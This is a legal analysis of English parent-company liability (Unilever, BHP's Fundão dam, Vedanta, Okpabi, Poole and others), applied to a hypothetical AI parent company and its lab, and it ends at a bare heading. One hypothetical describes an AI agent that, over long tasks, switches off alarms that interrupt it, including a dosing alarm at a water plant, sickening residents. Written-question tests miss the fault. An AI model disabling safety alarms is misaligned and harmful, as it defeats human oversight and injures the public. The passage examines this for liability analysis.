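*AAA v Unilever plc* (2018) never reached trial, because the Court of Appeal found no arguable case against the parent. After Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007, armed crowds attacked a Unilever subsidiary's tea plantation, killing some of the people who lived and worked there and injuring many others. Survivors said that the parent should have made sure the plantation was prepared for ethnic violence. Unilever's group-wide requirements on managing risks and crises left local managers to make their own plans, and the evidence was that the managers had done so without any relevant advice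 from the parent about political unrest.

Lord Justice Sales gave the leading judgment in the Unilever case, less than five months after dissenting in favour of the Shell claimants. His view of the law was the same in both cases, but the facts differed. In his view, Shell had technical experts at head office, mandatory engineering rules and a chain of command that might extend to the pipelines, whereas Unilever had done little more than tell its subsidiaries to have a plan.

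Both decisions came before *Vedanta*, and a court would now be more reluctant to dismiss a claim like the Kenyan one without disclosure. But the Supreme Court refused the Kenyan claimants permission to appeal in 2019, a few months after deciding *Vedanta*. A claim is still weak if it rests on a general instruction to manage risk, with no sign that anyone at the parent advised on the risk in question or checked how the subsidiary was handling it.

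### BHP and the Fundão dam

The Shell papers are allegations, and the Unilever claim ended before disclosure. In the litigation over the Fundão dam in Brazil, by contrast, a judge in London heard months of evidence about how a multinational dealt with a company it part-owned.

The dam held back tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people, destroying a village and releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of waste into the valley of the River Doce. Samarco, a 50:50 joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale, owned and operated the dam. More than 600,000 claimants sued BHP's English and Australian parent companies, which at the time of the collapse had separate stock exchange listings but the same directors and management. Mrs Justice O'Farrell (2025) found both companies liable in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK)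 Limited & Anor*.

The judge applied Brazilian law, as the parties had agreed. Under Brazil's environmental legislation, anyone directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity is strictly liable for the damage, so claimants need not prove carelessness. Brazilian courts ask who controlled the activity, took part in it or created the risk, and also consider who financed it and who profited. A claimant under English law could not rely on financing or profit in the same way, because investing in a business and collecting its dividends does not create a duty of care. Linklaters, in *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*, told its clients that the judgment does not reflect English principles on mass claims. The judgment does not establish how much involvement is enough for negligence in English law, but it does show what sort of evidence can persuade a judge that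 a shareholder was involved.

The parties agreed that under Brazilian law a controlling shareholder is not liable merely for having and using its power, and BHP argued that the claimants had proved nothing more. Mrs Justice O'Farrell rejected that argument. She said that a shareholder who only votes on strategy, dividends and executives' pay is unlikely to become responsible for the company's activities, but one who uses the same power "at a more granular level", on detailed business decisions and operations, could. Lord Hamblen's distinction in English law between control and management would divide the evidence in much the same way.

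BHP could not run Samarco alone with its half share, but almost nothing important could happen without its agreement. It held the shares through a Brazilian holding company that had no employees, at least in 2012. BHP and Vale appointed all of Samarco's directors and could agree in advance how they should vote. If a director refused to follow an agreed instruction, the shareholders could take the decision themselves at a general meeting. The shareholders' agreement provided for an independent team of executives, but the board chose the chief executive and had to approve the others. This showed that BHP and Vale could jointly control Samarco. As in the English cases, the judge still had to determine what BHP had done with that opportunity.

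#### Committees and appointments

BHP had at least one member on every committee and sub-committee of Samarco's board. Its iron ore managers chose these members, and the sub-committees they joined dealt with matters as specific as waste disposal and the tailings dam. BHP's managers met before each Samarco board meeting to settle their position, and their senior representative also went through the agenda with his counterpart from Vale. One BHP witness could not remember any disagreement between directors that needed a vote.

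In 2011 the two shareholders decided to replace Samarco's chief executive. A BHP executive wrote in an email that they had met the new chief executive and divided his work into "things we require" and "things we recommend". BHP's team in Brazil also sent Samarco monthly spreadsheets with deadlines for work on costs, production, risk and critical incidents.

#### Risk and audit

Samarco had its own risk managers, and until 2013 BHP mostly copied their assessments into its own records. After that BHP formed an independent view. For each major risk, it named a BHP employee as the "owner" and made other employees owners of the controls meant to prevent it. Guilherme Ferreira, a BHP project manager, was responsible for five controls against a failure of the dam, including the dam's design and monitoring. He visited the site and recorded details like the width of the beach, the strip of sand that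 kept the wettest waste away from the structural part of the dam. In June 2013 another BHP employee emailed to ask whether the dam's risk rating was correct, because a recent study suggested that a collapse would kill far more people than BHP had thought.

Samarco had no internal auditors and relied on its shareholders for that work. BHP's auditors inspected the site, interviewed the people in charge of particular controls and graded each problem from Priority 1, the most serious, to Priority 3. Samarco's managers had to say what they would do about each problem, who would do it and by when. The auditors then checked whether the work had been done. If Samarco had been a BHP subsidiary and English law had applied, this would have been strong evidence on route 3.

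#### Decisions to expand

The Fundão dam took the waste from Samarco's third pellet plant, which turned iron ore into pellets for steelmakers. BHP's board approved its US$589 million share of the plant's cost on 19 October 2005, and Samarco's board approved the project the following day. A BHP witness accepted that BHP's representatives on Samarco's board would not have voted for the project if BHP's board had not agreed first. BHP followed a similar procedure for a fourth plant, which Samarco's board approved in 2011 and which greatly increased the waste going to the dam. Mrs Justice O'Farrell found that BHP and Vale had in reality taken both decisions.

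Large companies commonly insist on approving an investment of that size, and the approval alone would resemble the spending decisions that the Chancellor discounted in *Okpabi*. But BHP's people stayed involved after the approval. They sat on the fourth plant's steering committee, which could change the project's scope, schedule and budget within a limit. In 2015 they discussed the engineering and safety of a plan to raise the dam further.

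#### What the judge concluded

BHP argued that Samarco had its own large, capable teams, that BHP played a fairly peripheral part in their projects, and that trying to influence or monitor how Samarco managed risk was not the same as controlling it. BHP's internal rules also classed Samarco as an "Independent Joint Venture". The judge was not persuaded by this label, because BHP's definition covered businesses that it jointly operated or could influence through appointments, and Samarco's governance document described a company that acted on its shareholders' decisions instead of pursuing its own business purpose. She held that BHP was directly or indirectly responsible for the operation of the dam, and therefore strictly liable for the damage.

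She also found BHP liable for fault, which is closer to English negligence. According to Linklaters' summary, BHP had assumed responsibility for assessing and reducing risk at Samarco and for managing the dam, which created a duty under Brazilian law to avoid causing harm through negligence. BHP knew or should have known that the dam had inadequate drainage and other defects and that further studies were needed, but the dam kept getting higher. A separate claim that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder failed because outsiders could not sue for breach of the relevant duties.

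On the same evidence, an English court would probably find that BHP had shared in managing the dam's risks. It would still have to decide, under English rules, whether BHP had made the danger worse or had assumed responsibility to the people downstream, and the analysis under Brazilian law does not resolve either question.

### Where the BHP case stands

BHP has almost certainly run out of ways to challenge liability. On 19 January 2026, Mrs Justice O'Farrell (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, refused BHP permission to appeal. She observed that her main judgment assessed factual and expert evidence and decided issues of Brazilian law, which English courts treat as questions of fact. She also ordered BHP to pay 90% of the claimants' costs of the first trial. The claimants had asked for £113.5 million of this in advance. She allowed £43 million, which BHP did not have to pay until the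 courts had dealt with its attempt to appeal.

On 6 May 2026, the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal on all but one ground. According to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP*, the court thought the procedural irregularity BHP alleged was simply the trial judge preferring the claimants' case. Lord Justice Fraser, who as a High Court judge had dismissed the claims against Shell's parent in 2017, gave the leading judgment. A party ordinarily cannot appeal to the Supreme Court when the Court of Appeal refuses permission. The one ground that went forward concerns the interest BHP must pay on the claimants' costs, and the Court of Appeal provisionally listed that appeal for October 2026.

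The claimants have not yet won any damages. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHP wins ruling tied to claims it funded litigation* reported that the second trial, on compensation, was due to begin in October 2026, but Solicitors Journal later gave the date as 2027–2028. The court may also have to decide how far about 200,000 claimants gave up their rights when they accepted compensation in Brazil.

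Two law firms are fighting over who should represent the claimants, who number 442,000 according to *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026). The High Court ruled for the existing firm in October, and the Court of Appeal has since agreed to hear an appeal (Rose, 2026, *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*). BHP says the dispute has disrupted preparations for the compensation trial (Law360, *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*). This appeal will not reopen the question of BHP's liability.

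### Three versions of Holdings and Lab

#### Holdings only issues the framework

Suppose Holdings writes its framework and sends it to Lab, but never asks whether Lab has run the tests and never sees the results. The residents should then lose on routes 1 and 3, for much the same reason as the Kenyan survivors lost against Unilever. Even if Holdings had also appointed Lab's head of safety, this would make little difference, since *Thompson* suggests that this person would ordinarily be working for Lab.

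The residents might still get past the early stages of the case. They would argue that they cannot know what Holdings did until they see its emails, and after *Okpabi* a judge may well let them find out. If the emails confirm that Holdings did nothing, the residents will need to show that the framework itself was faulty or rely on what Holdings told the public.

#### Holdings audits compliance

Suppose Holdings sends auditors to Lab twice a year. They sample test records, grade the problems they find and return to check whether Lab has fixed them. This is what route 3 describes, so the residents' claim should at least go to trial. A yearly questionnaire that Lab fills in would be much weaker evidence.

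At trial, *Tindall* would create a difficulty for the residents because, if Holdings' auditors carelessly overlooked a missing test, the residents were no worse off than if Holdings had never sent auditors. Holdings would also argue that it was protecting its investment and had never undertaken to protect people who drink the water. Lord Justice Simon took a similar view of Shell's interest in Nigeria. He distinguished head office's concern that proper controls should exist from exercising control itself.

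The residents' best answer might come from Lab's staffing records. Samarco had no internal auditors because its shareholders did the auditing. If Lab closed its own checking team for the same reason, and Holdings knew or should have known this, a careless audit by Holdings could have left the residents worse off.

Otherwise the residents would have to argue that Holdings had assumed responsibility for their safety, and older cases about inspectors have had different outcomes. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor allowed a damaged ship to continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.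 The residents would rely on *Perrett*, because they too suffered physical injury. But that inspector could have kept the aircraft on the ground by withholding his certificate, whereas Holdings' auditors can only report what they find.

#### A Holdings committee must approve each release

Holdings could give itself the same kind of power as the aircraft inspector. Suppose Lab can't release a model until a committee of Holdings' employees has studied the test results and voted to release it. The residents could then rely on route 1, because deciding whether a model is safe to release is the activity that led to their illness. They would say that Holdings and Lab released the model together, which sounds much more like causing harm than failing to prevent it.

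Holdings could reply that without the committee, Lab would have released the same model on its own authority, so the committee could only have reduced the danger. That is persuasive if Lab makes a full decision of its own and the committee only has a chance to object. It is less persuasive if Lab's managers pass the results up and wait for a decision, because then only people who work for Holdings decide whether the model is safe. No English court has had to choose between these arguments in a case about a parent company, but the residents seem to have the better argument on the second set of facts.

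What the committee approves and whom its members act for also matter. If it approves only the launch budget, Holdings is doing what most parents do with large sums of money. If Lab had set up the committee and invited two people from Holdings to join, Holdings could cite *Thompson* and argue that they were acting for Lab when they voted. The residents would then look for evidence like that which emerged about BHP, such as an earlier meeting at Holdings to decide how the two should vote.

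The committee might have the power to decide on releases without really using it. Perhaps it meets for ten minutes, sees a one-page summary and has never rejected a model. The claimants against Shell alleged that the parent's people managed the subsidiary's operations even though the subsidiary had the formal power. In this case Holdings would have the formal power, but it could argue that it had never managed releases. That argument would require Holdings to admit that its safety committee did not review safety, and Lab's engineers might then testify that they had relied on the committee for that review.

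## When the parent's policy is itself faulty

Route 2 covers the case where a parent gives its subsidiaries a bad safety rule and a subsidiary injures someone by following it faithfully. It applies even if the parent never asked about the rule again after issuing it, and so did not manage or enforce anything.

### Lord Briggs's argument from the asbestos factory

In the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs built the idea on *Chandler*, in which Cape's subsidiary had inherited Cape's method of making asbestos board in open-sided buildings. He said the result "would surely have been the same" if the dust had harmed people on neighbouring land. He then imagined that Cape had written the method into a group-wide policy that subsidiaries around the world applied, and found it difficult to see why that would make Cape any less responsible.

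This is partly persuasive, since handing over a dangerous method in a manual seems no better than handing it over with a factory. But in *Chandler*, Cape also employed the group's doctor and chemist and knew what the factory was like, and the Court of Appeal relied on that knowledge when it upheld the judgment. If Cape had only issued a manual, Mr Chandler might have lost.

Lord Briggs also approved Lord Justice Sales's comparison in the Unilever case, that the law treats a parent like any outsider, such as a consultant who advises the subsidiary. If an engineering consultant specifies pipe that is too thin and it bursts, the consultant's lack of power over the oil company that laid the pipe would be a poor defence, because the complaint is about the specification.

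Lawyers have disagreed about whether a parent needs control for a duty to arise. Candey's *English parent company liability for actions of non-UK subsidiaries* took *Okpabi* to indicate that a duty requires "de facto operational control", though it also accepts that a parent could assume a duty simply by adopting standard policies. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms Zambia Environmental Group Claims Can Proceed Against Parent Company*, a faulty policy can make a parent liable even if the parent plays no part in implementing or overseeing it.

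Mondaq's reading fits the judgments better. Lord Briggs gave the faulty guideline as a counterexample to Vedanta's argument that policies alone can never create a duty. It would not be a counterexample if a parent owed a duty only when it also ran the operation.

The Court of Appeal had come close to the same point in 2017, at an earlier stage of the Zambian case. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Lungowe v Vedanta appeal highlights important points regarding parent company liability*, one circumstance that could create a duty was the parent's direct responsibility for devising the policies whose adequacy was in dispute. The court was applying the *Caparo* test, which the Supreme Court has since ruled out for these cases, but who wrote the policy still matters under route 2.

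### What makes an error systemic

Neither Supreme Court judgment defines a systemic error. The asbestos example suggests that the fault must lie in the method itself, so that people who follow it correctly still get a dangerous result. Nobody at the Uxbridge factory had to make a mistake for the dust to escape. Similarly, if a group rule calls for pipeline inspections every ten years and the pipes corrode through in five, a subsidiary can keep to the schedule and still spill oil. If an inspector misses one rusty joint, however, that is an ordinary error rather than a systemic one.

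A rule might also be safe in most places and dangerous in one. Lord Briggs referred to harm caused when "a particular subsidiary" applies the guideline, so the claimants presumably need not show that it caused harm everywhere. In 2018 the Chancellor thought it significant that Shell's policies did not seem to have been tailored to Nigeria, because this suggested that the parent was not running the Nigerian business. This was one of Shell's better arguments, but on route 2 the claimants could use it against Shell. They could make the untested argument that the lack of tailoring was the error, if a standard suited to quiet countries took no account of organised oil theft.

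Gaps in a policy are harder to classify. If a policy covers corrosion but doesn't mention theft, the subsidiary remains free to post guards, and the parent can argue that its policy didn't cause the harm. The claimants would have to answer that the parent presented the policy as complete, so local managers reasonably stopped looking for other dangers.

### What "as of course" requires

The subsidiary must also have applied the policy "as of course", which most naturally means routinely, without judging the policy for itself. If its own engineers compared the rule with the alternatives and chose it on the merits, the parent can argue that the subsidiary made the decision.

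Shell's internal documents show the kind of evidence that would matter. An express rule required ventures that Shell operated, including the Nigerian one, to apply the group's policies and standards. Some manuals mixed mandatory instructions with optional templates and examples of good practice. For oil spills, a business that could not meet certain requirements needed one of the group's expert centres to approve an alternative plan. A subsidiary that must ask permission to depart from a rule will probably follow it as of course. An optional template might also qualify if everybody copied it, but the claimants would have to prove this.

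The Chancellor had wanted evidence of enforcement, and discounted Shell's mandatory standards because the parent only "expected" the subsidiary to apply them. For route 2, an expectation should be enough if the subsidiary actually applied the standards. It should not matter much whether it did so out of obedience, habit or a shortage of engineers.

### A sound policy that the subsidiary ignores

Suppose instead that the group rule requires an inspection every two years, which is often enough, but the subsidiary skips several and a pipe bursts. The people living nearby would have been safer if the subsidiary had followed the rule. Any complaint against the parent must then be that it failed to enforce the rule or falsely claimed to be supervising, and neither belongs under route 2.

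The Zambian villagers' case was of this kind, since they did not criticise Vedanta's standards. White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care* therefore reads the ruling as applying the points about enforcement and public claims to the facts, but not the point about policies alone. Lord Briggs discussed systemic errors in response to a legal argument, and did not find that Vedanta's policies might contain any.

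Claimants often won't know at first which kind of case they have, and they can plead both. But at trial they will have trouble proving that the subsidiary followed the inspection rule as a matter of course and also ignored it at the same pipe. If a policy was both faulty and ignored, its fault caused no harm.

A rule can be too impractical to follow, for example if a framework demands three months of testing from a company that releases a model every month. One could fairly call that policy badly designed, but it falls outside Lord Briggs's example because the subsidiary never implemented it.

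### Why no court has decided the point

The Nigerian claimants came closer to pleading route 2 than the Zambian claimants had. They alleged that Shell's mandatory policies, standards and manuals had failed to protect them. But they had still not identified a systemic error in any of those documents when the UK Supreme Court left the route open in February 2021.

The claimants amended their pleadings that summer. According to Mrs Justice O'Farrell's summary in the High Court's *Alame & Others v Royal Dutch Shell plc & Anor* (2022), they accused the Shell companies of failing to take reasonable steps to protect the pipelines from interference, prevent spills and clean up afterwards. She did not mention a fault in a group policy, but she was dealing with case management and did not need to set out every allegation. Solicitors Journal describes the "systemic failures" that the Bille claimants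 now allege as failures in pipeline operations. Alleging systemic failures does not bring the claim within route 2, because a company can systematically fail to follow an excellent policy.

No English court appears to have ruled on route 2 since *Okpabi*, either at trial or on the preliminary question of whether a claimant has an arguable case. The BHP judgment is not such a ruling, because the judge applied Brazilian law and focused on how far BHP took part in running the dam.

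One reason may be that outsiders can rarely say what is wrong with a policy they have never read. The Nigerian claimants obtained Shell's safety framework only on the last day of their hearing in the Court of Appeal. People injured by an AI system, by contrast, could read the developer's framework before they sued. They might still need disclosure to get the detailed instructions for each test, which may not be public.

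### Holdings' faulty test

Suppose Holdings' framework requires Lab to ask every new model 500 written questions, and to pass the model if it refuses to answer the dangerous ones. The fault in Lab's model appears only when the model works as an agent for hours at a time. The model then starts to switch off alarms that interrupt its task. Lab asks the questions, records a pass and releases the model. At the water plant, an agent built on the model switches off an alarm on the dosing equipment, and the residents fall ill.

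The error looks systemic, because Lab could have asked the questions perfectly every time and still not found the fault. Lab also applied the test as a matter of course. Holdings need not have audited Lab, approved the release or even known about it.

Holdings' best reply may be that the test worked as intended. Holdings designed it to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon or attack a network, and never offered it as a check for accidents. On that view, the framework has a gap but no error. The residents would need evidence that Holdings meant a pass to clear the model for release generally, or should have known that Lab would treat it that way. A sentence in the framework saying that models that pass "may be released" would help them a good deal.

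*Tindall* is an obstacle here too, because if Lab would otherwise have released the model with no tests at all, a useless test left the residents no worse off. The residents have a much better case if Lab used to run long trials of its agents and stopped because the framework had replaced them, though they must still prove that those trials would have prevented their illness.

Finally, Lord Briggs was discussing guidelines for "inherently dangerous activities, such as mining", but he did not say that the principle was limited to them. Holdings might say that writing software is nothing like mining, but a company that has published a document about the catastrophes its models might cause would find it hard to argue that developing them is harmless.

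### If Lab's experts adapted the test

Lab's researchers may know far more about testing than anyone at Holdings. If they rewrote half the questions and added some of their own, Holdings would argue that Lab had exercised its own judgment and no longer followed the framework as a matter of course.

The answer should depend on what they were allowed to change. If they could have replaced the whole method but kept written questions, the choice was largely theirs. If the framework let them change the wording but required written questions, the blind spot came from Holdings. Lab's expertise would not help Holdings much in that case, because experts also follow mandatory rules they think are poor.

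They might even have warned Holdings that the test would miss faults in agents. An email from Holdings refusing to change the test would be excellent evidence for the residents. It would also suggest that Holdings was helping to manage Lab's testing, so the residents could rely on route 1 as well.

### If the framework is vague

Now suppose the framework says only that Lab must test each model adequately for severe risks before releasing it. Lab chooses the written questions itself. Holdings' instruction was correct, so the residents can't point to an error in it, and Lab had to decide what "adequately" meant in order to apply it. Their claim on route 2 would almost certainly fail. It would probably also fail if Holdings had merely told Lab to write its own plan, as Unilever did with its Kenyan managers.

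A detailed framework therefore exposes the parent to a greater risk of liability under this route than a vague one does. It contains more instructions that might be wrong and leaves the subsidiary less to decide. A claimant who obtained all of Shell's mandatory engineering practices could look for a mistake in each. This seems perverse, because it gives companies a reason to be vague on purpose when a detailed document is usually more useful.

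The extra exposure is easy to exaggerate, though. Detailed instructions written by competent people should prevent some accidents, and therefore some claims. A parent with a duty of care is also liable only if it was careless. A "systemic error" in a policy does not by itself prove carelessness, because a policy can contain a serious error that no reasonable company would have noticed at the time.

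### If the science was unsettled

That defence would matter a lot in AI, where testing methods change quickly. Suppose that when Holdings wrote its framework, researchers disagreed about how to test agents, and most developers relied on written questions. A year later, somebody shows that such questions miss a whole class of faults. The residents couldn't prove carelessness just by pointing to that discovery. They would need an expert to say that a reasonable company would have known not to rely on written questions when Holdings chose them.

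Holdings could use other developers' frameworks to show that its choice was normal. Lord Justice Simon noted that Shell's standards drew partly on those of its industry. A parent that adopts a respected outside standard generally has a better defence than one that invents its own. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence, though, because a whole industry can be careless.

The date of the release matters as well as the date of the framework. If the new research appeared in March and Lab released its model in September, the residents would ask why Holdings still required the old test. Holdings was still telling Lab how to test its models, so a court could treat the failure to update the framework as part of that continuing activity, much as it treats forgetting the handbrake as part of driving, though Holdings might call it a mere failure to update a document. The residents would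 want to know who at Holdings had read the research, and whether anyone at Lab had asked for a better test.

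## When a parent publicly claims to supervise

A parent with a sound policy may still face a claim if it told the public that it was supervising its subsidiary when it was not. This is route 4, and of the four routes it is the closest to a company publishing a frontier AI safety framework.

At the end of paragraph 53 of *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs said that a parent may become responsible to outsiders if its published materials present it as exercising "that degree of supervision and control" over its subsidiaries, even if it does not actually do so. His reason was that the parent's failure to act may be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

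He did not have to apply this to Vedanta, because the villagers were using the company's publications to show that it really had intervened at the mine. Freshfields' *Lungowe v Vedanta* describes his examples as obiter (not needed for the decision, and so not binding on later courts). In *Okpabi*, the UK Supreme Court cited the passage as an example of a duty that may arise "regardless of the exercise of control", but preferred not to rule on it. No English court appears to have held a parent liable on this ground.

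### The steps in Lord Briggs's argument

Two sentences leave a lot unsaid. To get from a public statement to a duty of care, and then to a breach of it, the argument seems to need four steps:

1. The parent told the public that it supervised the subsidiary's relevant activity.
2. By saying so, it undertook a responsibility to the people whom that activity might injure.
3. It did not do the supervising.
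4. The law treats someone who undertakes to protect others, and then does nothing, differently from a bystander.

The last step relies on the recognised exception for assumption of responsibility, which would help the residents get round *Tindall*. A defendant who has assumed responsibility for protecting people can owe them a duty even if it left them no worse off. Whether Holdings supervised Lab is a question of fact, and its records should show whether it did. The main difficulty is treating a public statement as an undertaking to particular people, since very little of what companies say in public is a promise to strangers.

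It also matters which wrong the residents are suing over. Cambridge University Press noted that the passage covers both omissions and representations, and Holdings may be at fault in both ways, because it said something untrue and failed to check Lab's tests. If the residents are suing over the false statement, somebody must have believed it and acted on it, because otherwise it did no harm. If they are suing over the failure to check, the statement matters only because it created the duty to check.

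Lord Briggs's word "abdication" fits the failure to check much better than the false statement, since saying something false does not by itself abdicate a responsibility. On that reading, Holdings could owe a duty to residents who had never heard of its framework. The older cases on assumption of responsibility make such a duty harder to establish.

### Whether anyone must have relied on the statement

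The modern law starts with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money by relying on a bank's careless reference for one of the bank's customers. The bank avoided liability only because it had disclaimed responsibility. It had no contract with the agency, but someone who undertakes to use a special skill for another person owes a duty of care if that person relies on it.

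Deka Chambers' *Assumption of Responsibility* (2019), by the barrister Andrew Warnock, explains two 2018 cases in which the UK Supreme Court made the reliance requirement quite strict. In *NRAM v Steel*, a solicitor gave wrong information to the lender on the other side of a mortgage transaction. The court said that the lender must reasonably have relied on the information, and that the solicitor should reasonably have foreseen that it would. In *Playboy Club v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro*, a bank gave a credit reference to a company without knowing that the company was asking on behalf of a casino. The bank owed the casino no duty, because it would have had to know that the reference was meant for the casino to rely on.

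The residents would lose under these rules. They had not read the framework, and Holdings did not publish it to help people decide whether to drink the water. But the rules come from cases where the claimants lost money by acting on information, and the residents were physically injured. Two later cases about children suggest the rules may be looser for physical harm, although the claimants lost both.

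#### The family in Poole

In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), a council had housed a mother and her two children next to a family who harassed them. The children said that the council's social workers should have protected them, but the UK Supreme Court held that the council had not assumed responsibility for doing so. Lord Reed explained that defendants rarely undertake expressly to take care. Courts more often infer an undertaking because the defendant could foresee that the claimant would rely on them to take care, as a patient relies on a hospital. The social workers had investigated and monitored the family's situation, but the family could not be expected to rely on that as a service. The mother no doubt worried about whether the council would act, but "anxiety does not amount to reliance".

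The family also had an email in which a council officer wrote of "our duty of care towards you and your family". Lord Reed gave it little weight because it did not seem to be about the social workers' functions and, in any event, a statement that a duty exists cannot create one by itself.

That was two months after *Vedanta*, but it does not necessarily rule out route 4, because announcing a legal duty is different from claiming to do a job. A doctor who says that she owes her patients a duty of care hasn't told them what she will do. If she says that she will look at an X-ray tonight, the patient knows not to ask anyone else. A parent's statement that "we check every model" is closer to the doctor's statement about the X-ray.

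*Poole* is still a serious problem for the residents. Lord Reed found no sign that the family had entrusted their safety to the council, or that the council had accepted responsibility for it, even though the council had assigned social workers to the family. Holdings, by contrast, had never dealt with the residents.

#### The children in HXA

*HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023) concerned two children abused at home. In one case, the council decided to do "keeping safe" work with a girl but did not do it. The justices held that neither the decision nor the failure to carry it out was an assumption of responsibility. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023), the council's decisions were only preparatory steps towards a possible application for a care order.

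Holdings would cite this to show that a company can decide on a safety measure and then neglect it without owing anyone a duty of care. The residents would answer that the council made its decision internally, whereas Holdings published its claim. They would also cite the court's statement elsewhere in the judgment that a council can assume responsibility for a child without "specific reliance" by the child on anything the council said or did. Lord Briggs agreed with the judgment.

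Lawyers disagree about how far that second point applies. The court contrasted children in need of protection with people who lose money because of a misrepresentation. If the type of harm is what matters, the residents are in the same position as the children. But Neyers (2023), in *HXA v Surrey County Council; YXA v Wolverhampton City Council*, argued that the court had confused two kinds of relationship. Anyone who takes over a parent's role must use it for the child's benefit, whether or not the child relies on them. When someone invites others to rely on a service, however, the harm comes from that reliance. If Neyers is right, *HXA* gives the residents little help, since Holdings has not taken them into its care.

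In the same email exchange, the Oxford law professor Matthew Dyson wondered what claim, if any, remained for "failures to carry out promised investigations". He thought they would not easily fit within assumption of responsibility. A parent that promises to check a subsidiary's tests and never does has failed in much the same way.

#### Reliance by the water company

The residents may do better if they stop trying to prove that they themselves relied on Holdings. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), an educational psychologist owed a duty to a child whose needs she had assessed, because she could foresee that the child's parents would rely on her advice. The child suffered the harm without being the person who relied on the advice.

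Suppose the company that runs the water plant skipped its own trial of the agent because it had read Holdings' statement that Holdings checks every model. The residents' safety depends on the water company's decisions, a little as a child's safety depends on its parents' decisions. If Holdings knew or should have known that customers were dropping their own checks, the residents would also have an answer to the objection from *Tindall*, because the statement itself would have left the residents worse off.

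No court has tested this comparison. One weakness is that the parents in *Phelps* received advice about their own child, while the water company read a general public statement. Still, it is far more believable that a water company read an AI safety framework than that thousands of people studied one before using their tap water.

These cases suggest that a resident probably does not need to have read the statement, but that publishing it will not be enough by itself. The residents will need some further fact that connects Holdings with their safety, such as a customer's reliance on its checks or a specific assurance that Holdings gave a regulator.

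### What the statement has to say

Lord Briggs's phrase "that degree of supervision and control" refers to his previous sentence, about parents that use training, supervision and enforcement to see that subsidiaries carry out a policy. The parent must therefore have claimed to do things of that kind, and Holdings could describe its role in several ways without claiming that much.

Suppose Holdings publishes "We have a safety policy that covers every model in the group." That is true as long as the policy exists. Holdings has not claimed to supervise anyone, so it cannot have abandoned any supervision. If the policy is bad, the residents could explore a claim under route 2, but they have none under route 4.

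"Our subsidiaries must comply with our safety policy" goes a little further. Holdings now says that it gives Lab orders, but it doesn't say that it checks whether Lab obeys them, though many readers will assume it does. A head teacher who tells pupils to wear helmets when they cycle to school has not promised to check that they do. This sentence would probably fail too, unless the document elsewhere described how Holdings finds out about breaches and deals with them.

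"We monitor and enforce compliance" is much closer to what Lord Briggs described. If nobody at Holdings monitored or enforced compliance, the residents can at least start their argument, but they may still have trouble showing that the sentence was untrue. If Lab filled in a questionnaire once a year and somebody at Holdings read the answers, Holdings could say it had monitored Lab.

The residents would much prefer a sentence like "Our safety team reviews the results of every dangerous-capability test before any company in our group releases a model." It identifies who does the work, what they look at and when. A judge could check the team's records to see whether the review took place.

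The size of the parent can affect how a court reads such claims. The *Draft Statement in Intervention*, which the International Commission of Jurists and a British coalition of campaign groups prepared for the Vedanta case, reports that Vedanta told the Supreme Court it had 19 employees. It argues that so few people could not have carried out Vedanta's "sustainable development agenda" themselves, so the company's public statements about the agenda must have meant that it controlled and directed its subsidiaries. A defendant could reply that 19 people could not have supervised much either. But if the parent has publicly claimed to supervise, that reply means its own claim was untrue, which moves the dispute from route 3 to route 4.

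#### How much the parent undertook

The wording also limits the responsibility. The outcome in *Michael* depended on what the call handler had promised, and courts would probably read a framework in the same way. If Holdings says only that it reviews tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, it has not undertaken to look for agents that switch off alarms at a water plant. The residents would need a broader statement, perhaps that Holdings reviews every model for risks of serious harm to the public. That would also help show that the undertaking was meant for people like them.

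In *Patchett v Swimming Pool & Allied Trades Association* (2009), the Court of Appeal read a public claim narrowly even though the claimant had relied on it. Mr Patchett found a swimming pool installer through the trade association's website. According to SCL's *Web Site Representations and a Duty of Care* (2009), the site said that its pool installers were "fully vetted before being admitted". The installer was not a full member, and it went into liquidation. Mr Patchett lost by two to one. The majority found that the association had said nothing about whether its members would stay solvent, and that he had not taken the further steps the site recommended before signing a contract.

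A court might be more generous to someone who fell ill than to Mr Patchett, who had lost money. But a judge would read Holdings' statement in context too. If the same document told customers to test every agent before connecting it to dangerous equipment, the water company's reliance on Holdings' checks would look less reasonable.

#### A policy for everyone and a promise to one person

A gambling case may be the hardest for the residents to answer. Graham Calvert, a pathological gambler, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from betting. William Hill had a self-exclusion policy but failed to follow its own procedures, and Calvert lost about £2 million in the second half of 2006.

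In *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), Mr Justice Briggs did not accept that the bookmaker had assumed responsibility to all its problem gamblers by developing a social responsibility policy. But it had agreed to bar Mr Calvert when he asked, which created a limited duty to him. CMS's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* reports that Mr Calvert still lost, because he would have ruined himself anyway. Briggs, by then Lord Briggs, wrote paragraph 53 of *Vedanta* eleven years later.

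The two judgments are hard to reconcile. If a company does not assume responsibility to its own customers by adopting a policy to protect them, it is hard to see how it could assume responsibility to strangers by publishing one. The residents can say that adopting a policy is not the same as claiming to enforce it. They can also say that courts are especially reluctant to make one person protect another from himself, and that Mr Calvert chose to bet, while they only drank their water.

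Both answers have some force, but a statement to the public still differs from a promise to a person who asked for one. The residents would have a considerably stronger case if someone had asked on their behalf. If the water company had written to ask Holdings whether it had reviewed this particular model, and Holdings had replied that it had, the case would look much more like Mr Calvert's, in which he asked to be barred.

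### Statements that the law requires

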